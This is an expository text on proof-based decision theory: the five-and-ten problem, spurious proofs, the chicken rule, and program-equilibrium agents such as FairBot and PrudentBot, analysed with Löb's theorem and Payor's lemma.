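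Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because only a proof in favour of the 5 can change what this agent does. An agent that tries short proofs first and acts on whichever comparison it proves will take the 10, since the proof that the 10 is better is very short. But if the designer replaces the environment with an equivalent program that is harder to predict, that proof gets longer, while the spurious proof in favour of the 5 stays almost the same length.

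More thinking does not correct the error, and because the agent never takes the $10, it never sees what it would have received. People also make absurd predictions about actions they won't take. Someone certain to take the $10 might say "I'd have to be blind to take the $5". That does no harm because the prediction is about the worse option, whereas the formal agent's absurd prediction is about the better one.

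Demski and Garrabrant doubt that making the agent less sure of what it will do is enough to solve the problem. An agent that is 95% confident it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the same proof on the assumption that it does. They have more hope for an agent that occasionally takes a random action at times it can't predict. If it plays many similar games, it can learn from experience what each action leads to.

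An agent that occasionally tries an action at random learns only the action's payoff when nobody expects it. For example, suppose an applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer would miss a rare random theft, but a habit of stealing would keep the applicant from getting the job. The same difference arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs. Against an opponent that reads code and cooperates with cooperators, a rare random defection may get 3, while a program that defects as a rule gets 1.

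### Searching from the best outcome down

Soares and Fallenstein define an algorithm that they call proof-based UDT, which avoids the five-and-ten error by its order of search. It needs no logical graph, because a proof about the environment's code takes account of every place where the agent's algorithm runs. It works as follows:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Take the first outcome o on the list. For each action a in turn, ask whether PA proves "if I take a, the outcome is o". If so, take a and stop.
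3. If no action passes, repeat step 2 with the next outcome.
4. If the list runs out, take the first action in alphabetical order.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, the outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the agent considers C before D. It first looks for a proof that an action yields 3. If it cooperates, so does its copy, and it gets 2, so there should be no proof of C → 3. If it defects, so does its copy, and it gets 1, so there should be no proof of D → 3 either. It then moves on to 2, finds a proof of C → 2, and cooperates.

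The first two searches need more care, because D → 3 would be provable if PA proved that the agent does not defect, so we check them along the chain of worlds. At world 0 every boxed statement is true, so the first search, for C → 3, succeeds and the agent cooperates. World 1 sees only world 0, where both copies cooperated and got 2. C → 3 is false there, but D → 3 is true because neither copy defected. The agent and its copy therefore both defect at world 1, and each gets 1. World 2 sees worlds 0 and 1, so both searches for 3 fail. The search for C → 2 succeeds, and the agent cooperates at world 2 and every later world.

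So the agent cooperates, but PA does not prove that it does. Because the agent defects at world 1, "if I defected, I would get 1" has a content that "if I defected, I would get 3" lacks. For this agent and opponent, proof search and the logical graph give the same answer, that the opponent would also defect if the agent did.

This works in general when the algorithm reasons about itself. Suppose PA proved that the agent does not take some action a. By explosion, PA would also prove that a leads to the best outcome on the list. The search checks that outcome first, so it would stop there, and the agent would take either a or another action that provably leads to that outcome. It can't take a, because then PA would have proved something false, so it would take the other action and get the best outcome. If instead PA doesn't prove of any action that the agent won't take it, every conditional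 the search finds is informative. In both cases the agent gets the best outcome that PA can prove is within its reach.

That guarantee covers only what PA can prove. Soares and Fallenstein note that the right proofs may not exist if the environment is random, or if it contains other agents that are searching for proofs about what UDT will do. The second case matters for the Prisoner's Dilemma because such agents are natural opponents.

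The algorithm does badly when it evaluates a different program. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1, and a program always picks Low. Soares and Fallenstein use proof-based UDT to find the best action available to that program, with Med considered before High. PA proves that the program does not pick Med, so PA also proves "if the program picks Med, it gets 3", and the algorithm returns Med as the best action. In the same way, it would conclude that CooperateBot could get 3 by defecting against DefectBot, although DefectBot never cooperates.

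The agent acts on its analysis of itself, so a spurious proof in favour of an action would lead it to take that action, which would refute the proof. But the program that always picks Low does so whatever UDT concludes about it. Soares and Fallenstein find this troubling and doubt that logical implication is the right way to formalize counterpossibles.

### What the first guess decides

Benson-Tilsen worked out exactly how the order of search affects the choice. For each action, his agent tries the possible payoffs in an order fixed for that action and keeps the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest kept payoff, or the later one in its list if two actions tie. He assumes that PA can prove each action's actual payoff.

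Under these assumptions, the agent keeps either the true payoff for an action or the first one it tries. It can keep a false payoff only if PA proves it. PA also proves the true payoff, so it must prove that the agent does not take the action. PA then proves every payoff for that action, and the agent keeps the first it tries. The agent's choice therefore depends only on each action's true payoff and the first payoff tried for it, not on the rest of the search order.

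The theorem uses a relation that Benson-Tilsen calls domination. One action dominates another if its true payoff and its first-tried payoff are both higher than the other's first-tried payoff. There is always exactly one action that dominates every action with a higher true payoff and is not dominated by any action with a lower true payoff, and the agent takes that action.

In the example above, taking the 5 has a true payoff and a first-tried payoff of 5, while taking the 10 has a true payoff of 10 and a first-tried payoff of 0. Both payoffs for taking the 5 are above that 0, so taking the 5 dominates taking the 10, and the agent takes the 5.

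Löb's theorem explains why domination has this effect. If PA proved that the agent does not take the 10, the agent would keep 0 as the value of taking the 10 and 5 as the value of taking the 5, so it would not take the 10. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves outright that the agent does not take the 10.

Now suppose the agent tries infinity first for both bills. No true payoff is higher than infinity, so neither action dominates the other, and the agent takes the 10, which has the higher true payoff. The chain of worlds shows how the two agents differ and that the second behaves much like proof-based UDT against its copy.

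| Agent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-and-ten, trying 5 and 0 first | takes the 5 | takes the 5 | takes the 5 |
| Five-and-ten, trying infinity first for both | takes the 10 | takes the 5 | takes the 10 |
| Proof-based UDT against its copy | cooperates | defects | cooperates |

The first agent takes the 5 in every world, so "if I take the 10, I get 0" is vacuously true in all of them. The second agent takes each bill in at least one world, and the environment always pays it the value of the bill it takes.

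Less extreme first guesses can also work, but only by luck. Suppose the agent first guesses 0 for both bills. If the 10 comes later in its list of actions, ties favour the 10, so the agent takes it. If the 5 comes later, taking the 5 dominates taking the 10, so the agent takes the 5. It then gets 5 instead of 10 because of a tie-breaking rule, which should matter only when two options are equally good.

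### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov had already found a direct way to get the same protection. Before looking for payoffs, the agent checks, for each action, whether PA proves that the agent will not take it. If it finds such a proof, it takes that action immediately. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. If PA proves only truths, the agent never finds such a proof, because acting on it would make a proved statement false. The rule therefore guarantees that there is no action PA proves the agent will not take.

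Slepnev uses Newcomb's problem to show how the rule works. PA proves from the environment's code alone that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. If PA also proved a spurious value, such as $42 for taking one box, the two values would contradict each other, so PA would prove that the agent does not take one box. The chicken rule would then make the agent take one box, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So PA proves only the genuine values, and the agent takes one box. Slepnev adds that the proof transfers easily to the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents.

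Trying infinite utility first has the same effect as the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent avoids some action, the agent would assign that action infinite utility and take it, or take another action to which it had also assigned infinite utility. Proof-based UDT also plays chicken implicitly, because it starts every search with the best possible outcome.

Benson-Tilsen proves that within his class of agents there is no other safe design. Suppose a designer knows the possible actions and payoffs but not which action pays what. If the action with the lowest first-tried payoff has one below some possible payoff y, another action might pay y. That action would then dominate the first, and the agent would never take the first action even if it paid far more than y. The designer can rule this out only by setting every first-tried payoff to infinity or to the highest possible payoff. The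 result covers agents that know their own search order and have access to everything PA proves. Benson-Tilsen takes it as a reason to study agents that do not know all the consequences of their beliefs.

He is still not satisfied with the rule. The agent seems to deliberately undermine its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent able to edit its source code would keep it. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. The natural analogue is to immediately take any action the agent assigns probability zero, but in one leading framework this may only force those actions to have infinitesimal probability.

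*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* calls the rule a hack and describes an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it. Someone might prove from brain scans that the agent will picture only a 5, and also prove that if it chose 10, it would picture a 10. Together these facts imply any payoff at all for choosing 10, even though nobody has first proved which bill the agent takes. This objection fails against Slepnev's agent because the same two facts imply that the agent does not choose 10. PA therefore proves that too, and an agent with access to everything PA proves would trigger the rule. The objection does apply to an agent with a limited search, which might find the spurious payoff without ever proving that it does not choose 10. The post's more general complaint, that the rule blocks one kind of contradiction without explaining how counterfactuals ought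 to work, is also fair.

A more serious problem appears when the environment depends on what PA can prove about the agent. Suppose the $10 bill pays $10 unless PA proves that the agent will not take it, in which case it pays $0. The agent is proof-based UDT, and PA does not prove that it will leave the bill, so taking the bill would pay $10. But the only world on the chain where the agent takes the bill is one where □¬T is true, and there the bill pays $0. PA therefore proves "if I take the $10, I get $0", and the agent takes the $5. An opponent that chooses its move by proving things about the agent can create the same situation.

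The rule is also fragile against opponents that check their actions in a different order. Two exact copies of Slepnev's agent would cooperate, but a one-line difference in this order is enough to prevent it. Suppose one agent first checks whether PA proves that it won't defect, while its otherwise identical opponent first checks whether PA proves that it won't cooperate. At world 0 every such proof exists, so the first agent defects, its opponent cooperates, and the first agent gets 3. At world 1 they swap moves, and the first agent gets 0. So the only payoff that PA could prove for defecting is 3, and the only one it could prove for cooperating is 0. The same is true for the opponent. If both agents had these proofs, both would defect and get 1, which would falsify what PA had proved. Neither agent therefore finds a payoff for every action, and Slepnev's algorithm stops without choosing.

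### A malicious source of proofs

An agent might instead leave the proof search to a separate program and act on any proof it can verify. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) shows that such a program can steer the agent using only valid proofs.

In his example, action 1 pays 5 and any other action pays 10. A program Q gives the agent a proof. If it is a valid proof that some action pays u and every other action pays at most u, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, the agent solves the problem itself. Let X be the statement "action 1 pays 5, and any other action pays at most 5", where both halves are material conditionals about what the agent does. Q looks only for a proof of X.

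If X is provable, Q finds the proof, the agent checks it and takes action 1, and X is true because the agent takes no other action. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. So Q finds the proof, and the agent takes 5 when it could have had 10.

Q differs from an ordinary proof searcher only in that it skips the honest proofs. A designer could build something similar by accident. If the environment runs a long computation before paying 10, the honest proof that the other action is better must account for that computation. The spurious proof in favour of action 1 can leave it out, and so may be much shorter. A searcher that first tries statements likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first. This also makes it difficult to identify spurious conditionals by the length of their proofs. If the long computation ended in a payment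 of 0 instead, action 1 would be the right choice, but the agent might still choose it because of the spurious proof.

### Reasoning about a substitute

All of these failures begin with a proof about the agent's own move. A contributor to the Alignment Forum proposed removing this self-reference, and later returned to the idea in *A Rephrasing Of and Footnote To An Embedded Agency Proposal*. For each action, the agent writes down a program identical to itself except that it takes that action in this situation. It then proves what the environment would pay each program. Each program's move is obvious from its code and doesn't depend on what the agent concludes, so the argument from Löb's theorem fails. The agent finds that the program that takes the 5 gets 5 and the one that takes the 10 gets 10, so it takes the 10.

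This is program substitution, and it solves the five-and-ten problem. Benson-Tilsen had considered a similar search over possible policies and agreed that it would value each policy correctly in his setting. He set it aside because he wanted to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by deduction. A reader of the proposal objected that it amounts to Pearl's intervention on the agent's action, and so to causal decision theory. Program substitution might therefore fail on the problems that proof-based UDT was meant to solve.

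In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, substituting a fixed move for the agent's program favours cooperation only if the designer also substitutes it for the copy's program, which requires telling the agent where its copy is. If the designer replaces only the agent, the copy defects against the fixed move, so the agent would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The agent therefore defects, its copy reasons in the same way, and each gets 1.

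The proposal's author conceded a similar result for an opponent that reads source code and cooperates only when doing so makes the other player cooperate. Each substitute makes its move regardless of what the opponent does, so the opponent defects against both, and the agent defects in return. The author accepted this drawback because the method is designed to treat reliably making a choice the same as having committed to it in advance.

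## FairBot: cooperating when the opponent's cooperation can be proved

FairBot searches for a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. If P is "FairBot cooperates" and Q is "the opponent cooperates with FairBot", the rule is P ↔ □Q, where □Q means that PA proves Q, and ↔ means that the two sides are both true or both false. The rule doesn't include payoffs or what the opponent would do if FairBot defected. FairBot therefore never tries to work out the value of an action it won't take, which is where the agents in the five-and-ten problem go wrong.

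FairBot cannot be exploited if PA proves only true statements. When FairBot cooperates, PA proves that the opponent cooperates, so the opponent does cooperate. No program can therefore get 3 against FairBot, which would require defecting while FairBot cooperates. A program that defects gets 1, and one that provably cooperates gets 2.

### Two FairBots

Suppose two programmers write FairBot in different languages. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". Barasz and colleagues show that PA proves each of these lines:

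1. □B → A and □A → B, from the code of the two programs.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), from line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Both programs cooperate and each gets 2, whereas two CliqueBots with different texts would defect. Since no program gets more than 2 against FairBot, neither designer gains by submitting a different program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

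Two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different formal systems. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one uses PA+1 and the other uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two systems contradict each other, but both contain PA, which is enough for the proof. The second FairBot can be exploited, though. If its opponent is a program that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, the program will defect, but this FairBot will "prove" that the program cooperates and so cooperate with it.

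In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) imagines two FairBots running on computers in separate rooms and printing their moves at the same moment. What the second prints has no effect on the first, so a causal decision theorist would object that the second should print D and collect 3. Critch replies that no program can get this outcome against FairBot.

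His reply is correct, but it works by substituting one program for another. It covers every program a designer might submit, including DefectBot, but not what would happen if this same FairBot output D. PA doesn't settle that question either, because it proves that FairBot cooperates with its twin. Every conditional that assumes FairBot defects against its twin is therefore vacuously provable, though FairBot doesn't need such conditionals.

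### Why the two don't both defect

Mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. Neither FairBot has an instruction to cooperate without a proof that the other will, so if neither finds one, both defect, and then there was no cooperation to prove. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating*, a 2026 forum post, describes this as a circle of suspicion in which each player defects because the other might.

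Barasz and colleagues say that the "positive criterion for action" breaks the tie. FairBot cooperates because a proof exists and defects because none does. One can show that a proof exists by writing it down, but to show that none exists, one has to rule out every possible proof, and PA cannot do that even for a proof of 0 = 1.

Let J be the statement that both FairBots cooperate, and add ¬J to PA as an axiom. By line 4 above, the extended system proves that PA has no proof of J. PA has no proof of J exactly when the extended system is consistent, so the extended system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it must then be inconsistent, which means PA already proves J.

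In the chain of worlds, FairBot cooperates at a world if its opponent cooperates at every lower-numbered world. One participant in the discussion of the 2026 post compared this to a player in a repeated game who starts by cooperating but defects forever once the other player has defected. Two such players cooperate in every round. World 0 corresponds to the first round, and FairBot cooperates with anyone there.

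### The default action

Critch and colleagues study FairBot under the name DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They also study CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", which has the opposite default: it defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates.

CUPOD never exploits anyone, since it defects only against opponents that provably defect. That makes it seem nicer than FairBot, but two CUPODs defect against each other, even though one might expect both proof searches to fail and both programs to fall back on cooperation. If D is the statement that both defect, the code gives □D → D, and Löb's theorem gives D. The same reasoning makes two FairBots cooperate, because in each case finding a proof triggers the action that is not the default.

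The table shows each match along the chain, with the first program's move listed first. The programs are the versions without a limit on proof length.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 and above | First program's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | C, C | C, C | 2 |
| FairBot and DefectBot | C, D | D, D | 1 |
| CUPOD and CUPOD | D, D | D, D | 1 |
| FairBot and CUPOD | C, D | D, C | 3 |

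In the last match, FairBot exploits CUPOD. Neither program can prove what the other does, so each takes its default action, which is to defect for FairBot and to cooperate for CUPOD. Critch and colleagues conjecture the same result for proof searches with a length limit but leave it open. A proof would have to show that one program's search ends without finding a proof and that the other program cannot prove this.

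Critch and colleagues also draw a lesson for human institutions. Two organizations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection. If they then become transparent to each other, a prediction of defection can be self-fulfilling. The paper suggests that institutions adopt policies more like DUPOC's before they become transparent. This suggestion rests on an analogy, because organizations don't act on formal proofs.

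DUPOC also has a drawback. It cooperates only when it can verify that its opponent will cooperate, so it defects against an opponent that would cooperate but whose code is too complicated for DUPOC to verify this.

### Searches that have to stop

A real program can't search through every proof, so it must stop at some limit, say k characters. Critch counts characters rather than lines because a single line of a proof might be too long for any computer to store. Most people expect FairBot's cooperation to fail under such a limit, because each program seems to need a proof about the other's proof about its own proof, and so on, until the search reaches the limit and both defect.

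Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists this question. All of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation, such as that cooperating would be better for both. In later talks to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% predicted defection after discussing the question for five minutes.

They were wrong because Löb's theorem has a bounded version. Let □ₖA mean "A has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Critch's theorem, in the form needed here, applies to a proof system that can encode its own proofs reasonably compactly. If such a system proves "□ₖp(k) → p(k)" for all k at once, then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Now let p(k) be "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". The premise follows from FairBot's code, so the two cooperate whenever k is large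 enough.

The theorem holds because the proof of cooperation grows much more slowly than the search limit. Critch follows the steps of Löb's argument and counts the characters each one needs. The argument is the same for every k except where k itself appears, and writing k takes only about log k digits. The required proof therefore grows roughly like log k, while the search covers proofs of up to k characters, so the proof fits within the limit once k is large enough.

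A further theorem covers programs with different code and different limits on proof length. Each program must cooperate whenever there is a short enough proof that the other cooperates, and must allow longer proofs for opponents with longer code. Any two such programs cooperate once both limits are high enough. Critch and colleagues extend the idea to programs that choose randomly. Suppose each program cooperates with probability q when it proves that the other cooperates with probability at least q. Then, for any q of at least one half, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1.

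That is not yet a practical program, because searching all strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so a designer could have both programs try the known proof of cooperation first, and they would finish almost at once. Critch and colleagues think an ordinary computer could run such a match with existing proof software. They leave open how much the two programs could then differ.

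### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other but gives little sense of why. Its proof relies on an artificial sentence, "if PA proves me, then A", that has no obvious connection to either player. James Payor found a shorter proof of cooperation, which Critch presented in a 2023 forum post, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*.

Payor's lemma says that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. Under that assumption, PA proves each of these lines:

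1. x → (□x → x), because a true statement follows from anything.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by the first two rules for the box.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by the first rule.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Löb's theorem needs only line 4 as a premise, so Payor's lemma assumes more. But the lemma's proof doesn't need the artificial sentence or the third rule, □A → □□A. By the post's count, it takes about six lines of logic, compared with about eighteen for a proof through Löb's theorem.

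Critch applies the lemma to groups. Let E be "everyone in the group cooperates", and let □E mean that every member can prove E. The group is trustworthy in a narrow sense if □E → E, meaning that if every member can prove that everyone will cooperate, everyone will. Suppose each member cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy in this sense. Then □(□E → E) → E, and by the lemma everyone cooperates.

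The lemma may also apply to agents that are confident but not certain. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, posted a few weeks later, notes that Löb's theorem fails when high probability replaces proof, and proposes a version of Payor's lemma that still holds. Its author asked readers to check the mathematics. In November 2023, *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* reported a consistent formal system in which the modified rules hold.

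### A FairBot that supposes its own cooperation

For two players, the lemma suggests a program with the rule P ↔ □(□P → Q). It cooperates if PA proves "if my cooperation is provable, you cooperate". *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a forum post from March 2026, likens this to mentally simulating what the opponent will do if the program provably cooperates.

*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* restates the rule in terms of betrayal. I betray you if I defect even though there is a proof that you cooperate, which in symbols is □Q and ¬P. Under Payor's rule, a player defects exactly when it can't rule out that its opponent betrays it. In symbols, this is ¬P ↔ ◇(□P and ¬Q), where ◇ means "PA does not disprove".

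The proof that two such players cooperate is now elementary. First, a fair player never betrays anyone. If it has a proof that you cooperate, it also has a proof that you don't betray it, so it cooperates. Second, its opponent can prove this about it, and so cooperates. In symbols:

1. □Q → □(□P → Q), because Q → (□P → Q).
2. □Q → P, from line 1 and my rule. I don't betray you.
3. □P → Q, by the same argument from your rule. You don't betray me.
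4. □(□P → Q), from line 3 by the first rule for the box.
5. P, from line 4 and my rule.

The opponent's cooperation follows in the same way. One participant in the discussion found it odd to treat betrayal as entirely the opponent's choice, since it requires both the opponent's defection and a proof that I cooperate, and the second seems to be up to me.

### The same program twice

According to *Is there only one FairBot?*, another 2026 forum post, Payor's rule is equivalent to the original, although it looks like a different way of deciding. For any P and Q, PA proves that one rule holds exactly when it proves that the other does. The post substitutes □Q for P in Payor's rule, checks that the result is a theorem of provability logic, and applies a general theorem that such self-referential rules have only one solution. One can also derive each rule directly from the other.

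Start with the original rule, P ↔ □Q. If P holds, then so does □Q, and therefore □(□P → Q). The converse takes more work:

1. □Q → □□Q, by the third rule for the box.
2. □□Q → □P, because □Q → P.
3. (□P → Q) → (□Q → Q), from lines 1 and 2.
4. □(□P → Q) → □(□Q → Q), from line 3 by the first two rules.
5. □(□Q → Q) → □Q, which is Löb's theorem as PA itself can prove it.
6. □(□P → Q) → P, from lines 4 and 5 and the original rule.

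Now start with Payor's rule, P ↔ □(□P → Q). The proof of cooperation has already shown that □Q → P, so only P → □Q remains:

1. P → □(□P → Q), by Payor's rule.
2. □(□P → Q) → □□(□P → Q), by the third rule for the box.
3. □□(□P → Q) → □P, because Payor's rule gives □(□P → Q) → P.
4. P → □P, from lines 1 to 3.
5. P → □□P, from line 4 and the third rule.
6. P → □Q, from lines 1 and 5 by the second rule.

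Only the first derivation needs Löb's theorem. A single world that sees itself, which provability logic forbids, shows why. Two original FairBots could both defect there, since each would see the other defecting. Two of Payor's FairBots could not, because for one to defect, it would have to see a world where its own cooperation is provable, and the only world it sees is one where it defects. The form of Payor's rule is enough to exclude this mutual defection, while the original rule needs Löb's theorem to exclude it. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* acknowledges that the "magic" has moved from the proof of cooperation to the proof that the two definitions agree.

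The equivalence also gives a reason to doubt that Payor's FairBot works out how its opponent responds to it. Its rule contains a conditional about its own cooperation, but it makes the same moves as a program that checks only whether the opponent cooperates. The conditional is only a material implication, so any opponent that provably cooperates satisfies it.

*Is there only one FairBot?* then asks whether every unexploitable rank-0 modal agent that cooperates with itself is equivalent to FairBot. (A rank-0 modal agent decides based on what can be proved about its opponent's moves against it, without referring to any third program.) A commenter answered that this is true if the agent's rule has no boxes inside other boxes, and false otherwise. The rule P ↔ □□Q is a counterexample. A program that follows it cooperates with itself by Löb's theorem, and it is unexploitable because, if PA proves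 only truths, □□Q implies □Q, which implies Q. But it is slower than FairBot to defect against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates only at world 0, while this program also cooperates at world 1.

### What FairBot gives up

Against CooperateBot, the proof that the opponent cooperates is trivial. FairBot finds it, cooperates and gets 2, although defecting would have earned it 3.

FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot is hard to defend as a response to what the opponent would do. CooperateBot's code ignores its input, so all three readings of "what if I defected?" give FairBot a payoff of 3 for defecting, even though they disagree when the opponent is an exact copy. The March 2026 post treats the lost payoff as what fairness means, since FairBot plays fair instead of playing to win, while Barasz and colleagues count it as wasted utility.

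FairBot can't avoid the loss by searching for longer proofs, because CooperateBot and a second FairBot both cooperate with it at every world on the chain. These two opponents differ only in how they treat a defector, which FairBot never checks. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot checks this by also testing how its opponent plays against DefectBot.

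## PrudentBot: testing the opponent against a program that always defects

PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Otherwise, it defects. The first test is the same as FairBot's.

Let P be "PrudentBot cooperates", Q "the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot" and R "the opponent defects against DefectBot". PA+1 proves R exactly when PA proves that PA's consistency implies R, so PrudentBot's rule is P ↔ (□Q and □(¬□⊥ → R)).

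The second test replaces the question "what if I defected?" by substituting DefectBot for PrudentBot, so it assumes nothing logically false. R describes a match between the opponent and DefectBot, in which PrudentBot does not play. If the opponent passes both tests, PrudentBot gets a payoff of 2, while DefectBot would have got 1. If the opponent also cooperates with DefectBot, DefectBot would have got 3, and PrudentBot defects to get 3 as well.

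In the post announcing PrudentBot, LaVictoire, one of its designers, writes that the group wanted an unexploitable agent that would cooperate with itself and with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot. His earlier attempt, Masquerade, did not cooperate with the original FairBot. The group found nothing better until two members wrote software that computes the result of any match between reasonably simple modal agents.

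### Four matches

PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. Barasz and colleagues also prove what it does in four particular matches.

Against DefectBot, PrudentBot would need a proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 proves that no such proof exists, and therefore that PrudentBot defects.

CooperateBot passes the first test but fails the second. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PA+1 could prove the opposite only if it were inconsistent. PA+2 proves that PA+1 is consistent, and therefore that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

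For the match with FairBot, let A be "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot" and B be "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot".

1. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because PA+1 proves that PA has no proof of DefectBot's cooperation.
2. PA can check the proof in line 1, so PA proves that FairBot passes the DefectBot test.
3. A ↔ □B, from line 2 and PrudentBot's rule.
4. B ↔ □A, from FairBot's code.
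5. A and B, by the same use of Löb's theorem as for two FairBots.

Two PrudentBots cooperate by the same argument, because PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

On the chain of worlds, PrudentBot cooperates at a world if its opponent cooperated with it at every lower world and defected against DefectBot at every lower world except world 0. The table lists PrudentBot's move first and compares its payoff with FairBot's against the same opponent.

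| Opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above | PrudentBot's payoff | FairBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | D, C | 3 | 2 |
| DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | 2 | 2 |

### Why the second test needs PA+1

If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would defect against FairBot. FairBot does defect against DefectBot, but PA cannot prove this, because it would have to prove that one of its own proof searches fails. The modified PrudentBot would defect against its own copy for the same reason, and it would do no better than DefectBot in any of the four matches.

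Using PA+1 for both tests fails too, because PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that the DefectBot test needs a stronger system than the cooperation test, and that a much stronger system lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without becoming less safe.

For example, a PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+1 does not cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2. The second program defects against DefectBot only because PA+1 has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA+1 cannot prove that it has no such proof. In the discussion of Barasz and colleagues' paper, LaVictoire said he would submit a version that uses PA for the cooperation test and PA+N, for some large N, for the DefectBot test.

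### Why PrudentBot needs a third program

PrudentBot's rule mentions DefectBot, which takes no part in the match. A rank-0 modal agent would be neater, since it considers only what is provable about its opponent's moves against it. But Barasz and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.10) that any rank-0 modal agent that provably cooperates with FairBot also provably cooperates with CooperateBot. The theorem covers every rank-0 agent that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with it.

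Let X be the agent and q the statement that its opponent cooperates with it. X's rule is some formula φ(q) in which every q is inside a box. Write ⊤ for a statement that is trivially true, and assume that PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. PA then proves each of these lines:

1. X cooperates with CooperateBot ↔ φ(⊤), because CooperateBot provably cooperates.
2. X cooperates with FairBot ↔ φ(q), where q is now "FairBot cooperates with X".
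3. X cooperates with FairBot, by assumption.
4. □(X cooperates with FairBot), from line 3 by the first rule for the box.
5. q, from line 4 and FairBot's code.
6. φ(q) ↔ φ(⊤), because PA proves that q and ⊤ are equivalent, and provably equivalent statements are interchangeable even inside boxes.
7. X cooperates with CooperateBot, from lines 1, 2, 3 and 6.

FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with a program X that provably cooperates with them. They would act differently if X defected, but X cooperates with FairBot at every world on the chain, so their match doesn't show how FairBot responds to defection. A match between FairBot and DefectBot does show this, because DefectBot always defects.

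The theorem still applies if the rule mentions X's own move. Barasz and colleagues show that any such rule is equivalent to one that doesn't mention the move, as long as the move appears only inside boxes.

A natural rule of this kind is to cooperate if PA proves that the opponent makes the same move as oneself: P ↔ □(P ↔ Q). One participant in the discussion of the paper was troubled that this reasoning sounds obviously right but fails against CooperateBot. Q is provably true for CooperateBot, so the rule reduces to Henkin's sentence, P ↔ □P, which PA proves, and the agent cooperates. The moves match only because the agent itself provably cooperates, and CooperateBot would still have cooperated if the agent had defected. Another participant replied that ↔ is built from material conditionals, while the advice to cooperate with someone who mirrors you needs counterfactual ones.

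A different commenter proposed that the agent defect if PA proves a contradiction and otherwise apply the matching rule. With this added condition, the agent defects at world 0. CooperateBot cooperates there, so the moves differ, and the agent defects against CooperateBot at every later world. Two copies of the agent both defect at world 0, so their moves match and they cooperate from world 1 on. But FairBot cooperates at world 0 while the agent defects, so from world 1 on they both defect and each get 1.

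The commenter suggested that FairBot might be at fault. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with everyone, so defecting against it would be rational, yet FairBot punishes the agent for being willing to defect in that case. LaVictoire found the argument interesting but still thought that a good decision theory should achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot. His intuition is easier to defend if PA is consistent, because the agent then gives up a real payoff of 1 to play well in a case that never arises.

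*Yet More Modal Combat* later proposed an agent that uses a weak and a strong proof system and considers only the match it is in. The agent is meant to defect against CooperateBot but cooperate with itself and some FairBots. A commenter objected that it could cooperate with a FairBot only if that FairBot's proof system proved the weak system consistent, which would exclude FairBots with less powerful systems even though they plainly cooperate.

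### When DefectBot is a fair stand-in

PrudentBot's second test is useful only if the opponent's response to DefectBot indicates how it would respond if PrudentBot defected. The two responses can differ because DefectBot has different source code and defects in every match.

The difference in text does not matter to modal agents. Call two programs behaviourally equivalent if PA proves that they make the same move against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues show that a modal agent always treats behaviourally equivalent programs alike, so it reacts in the same way to DefectBot in any programming language. (CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it treats a rewritten copy of itself differently.)

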